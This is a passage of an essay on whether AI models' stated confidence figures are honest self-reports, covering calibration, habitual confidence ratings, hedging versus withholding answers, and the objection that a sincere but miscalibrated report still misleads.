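Other stated confidences look like habits of speech. A model that gives "95%" for more than half of its answers resembles a person who says "Fine, thanks" whenever asked how they are. The components that raise Qwen's and Llama's confidence ratings largely regardless of correctness fit this description. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that models' self-assessments reflect how each model tends to communicate, and that self-reports change with the framing of the context even when the task stays the same. A habit like this involves no intent to deceive, but "Fine, thanks" is harmless only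 because everyone knows the convention. Developers who know that users take "95%" literally bear some responsibility if they leave the habit uncorrected.

"Honest" also has a weaker sense, in which an honest self-report is just an accurate one. The fourth premise is then true by definition, but the conclusion is only that the two numbers differ, and the blame attached to lying doesn't carry over. Hofweber and colleagues instead suggest that someone whose expressions of certainty diverge from their credence is arguably incoherent, which is a failure of rationality rather than honesty.

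### Three ways to get the right number

A model's stated confidence can also match its internal confidence without being an honest self-report. Suppose a model says "70%" after every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its stated confidence matches its internal confidence whenever the latter is 0.70. But the match is a coincidence, because the model would still say "70%" if its internal confidence rose to 0.95 or fell to 0.30.

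Suppose a model is asked whether a bill will pass, finds "35%" on a forecaster's website and repeats it. Numbers copied this way vary from question to question and may be excellent, but they come from someone else. Lin and colleagues raised this kind of problem when they warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated speaker. Still, a person who trusts the forecaster may become 35% sure and say so honestly. The same would be true of a model if reading the forecast changed its own confidence and that confidence then produced the statement. One way to check would be to see whether the model also bets as if the chance were 35%.

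The last model has learned to give the right number based on the type of question. It gives "40%" for obscure composers and "90%" for capital cities, and both figures are accurate. Real models do something similar. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models tended to rate their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was slightly higher when the model already knew the fact, but this prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variance in confidence. GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with fame (0.31) than with knowledge (0.21), while one Claude model's correlated about equally with both (0.38 and 0.39).

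We could find out what this third model lacks by asking it for the birth years of two equally obscure composers, when it reliably recalls only one of them. If it states 40% confidence both times, the number does not depend on its confidence in the particular answer. But if it recalls neither year, its confidence may be only an estimate of the question's difficulty, and reporting that estimate would be honest, as it is when a person says, "I'm usually bad at dates, so maybe 40%."

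| Model | Does the number vary with the question? | Does it depend on internal confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | No | No |
| Copies a forecaster | Yes | Only if the forecast changes the model's own confidence |
| Judges by the look of the question | Yes | Only if its confidence rests on the same cues |

To be an honest self-report, a stated confidence has to match the model's internal state because that state produced it. Dependence on the state isn't enough, because a liar who adds 30 points to whatever they believe also gives numbers that depend on their beliefs. Changing the state and checking whether the number follows is the way to test this. Swapping hidden states between questions did change Gemma's ratings, which is evidence that the ratings depend on the internal state but not that they match it. Honesty doesn't require privileged access, since a report can be sincere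 even if an observer could have made the same estimate.

### The case for voicing uncertainty

In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues argue that models should express their internal uncertainty faithfully because models can't reliably tell which of their answers are wrong. In the studies they review, the AUROC for separating right from wrong factual answers is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

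One simulation used 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of them, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

The real loss of right answers may be higher than these figures. After discarding 52% of its right answers, the model would answer 36% of all questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of the answers it gave would still be wrong. With the same simulated scores, reducing that share to one in twenty would mean discarding roughly 97% of the right answers.

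Yona and colleagues therefore propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a batch of answers, about 60% of them are right, and withholding the whole batch would lose those. Giving every answer with a suitable hedge keeps the right ones and warns the reader that any of them may be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor, whom we trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, not for knowing everything. The model will still make some errors with high internal confidence. They call these "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

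They also argue that faithfulness is achievable, because the model only has to detect its internal confidence and put it into words, without knowing whether the answer is true. The task is harder than this suggests. A single run contains no record of how often repeated answers would conflict, so the model has to estimate it.

Hedging doesn't remove the trade-off between useful answers and errors. A reader who gets 100 answers marked "60%" still doesn't know which 40 are wrong. But it makes sense to let the reader decide whether to rely on an answer, because the reader knows how serious a mistake would be and can accept a 60% answer in a pub quiz but check one about a drug dose.

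### When a sincere report misleads

The strongest objection comes from Chen and colleagues, who argue that a measure that faithfully reflects a model's confidence in a hallucination is "an accomplice to the error". They accept that measuring what a model believes is useful for research, but think a measure meant to keep people safe has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

If a model has 95% internal confidence in a set of answers but only 60% of them are right, faithfully reporting "95%" misleads readers as badly as a lie would. The example of the 60% batch avoids this problem only by assuming good calibration. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) therefore calls for both an accurate assessment and faithful communication of it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that every model should provide calibrated uncertainty to the system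 around it, and treats what to show users as a separate design decision. A developer following this advice could display "60%", which would be more useful than "95%" but would not be the model's report of its own state.

A person who felt 95% sure but learned that only 60% of their answers of this kind were right would usually become less sure, and could then sincerely say "60%". A model's internal confidence doesn't change just because its developer has measured its accuracy. Until the developer retrains the model or gives it that information in a form it can use, "95%" may still be an honest report by the model. But a developer who knows the model's record and shows users that number without a warning is misleading them.
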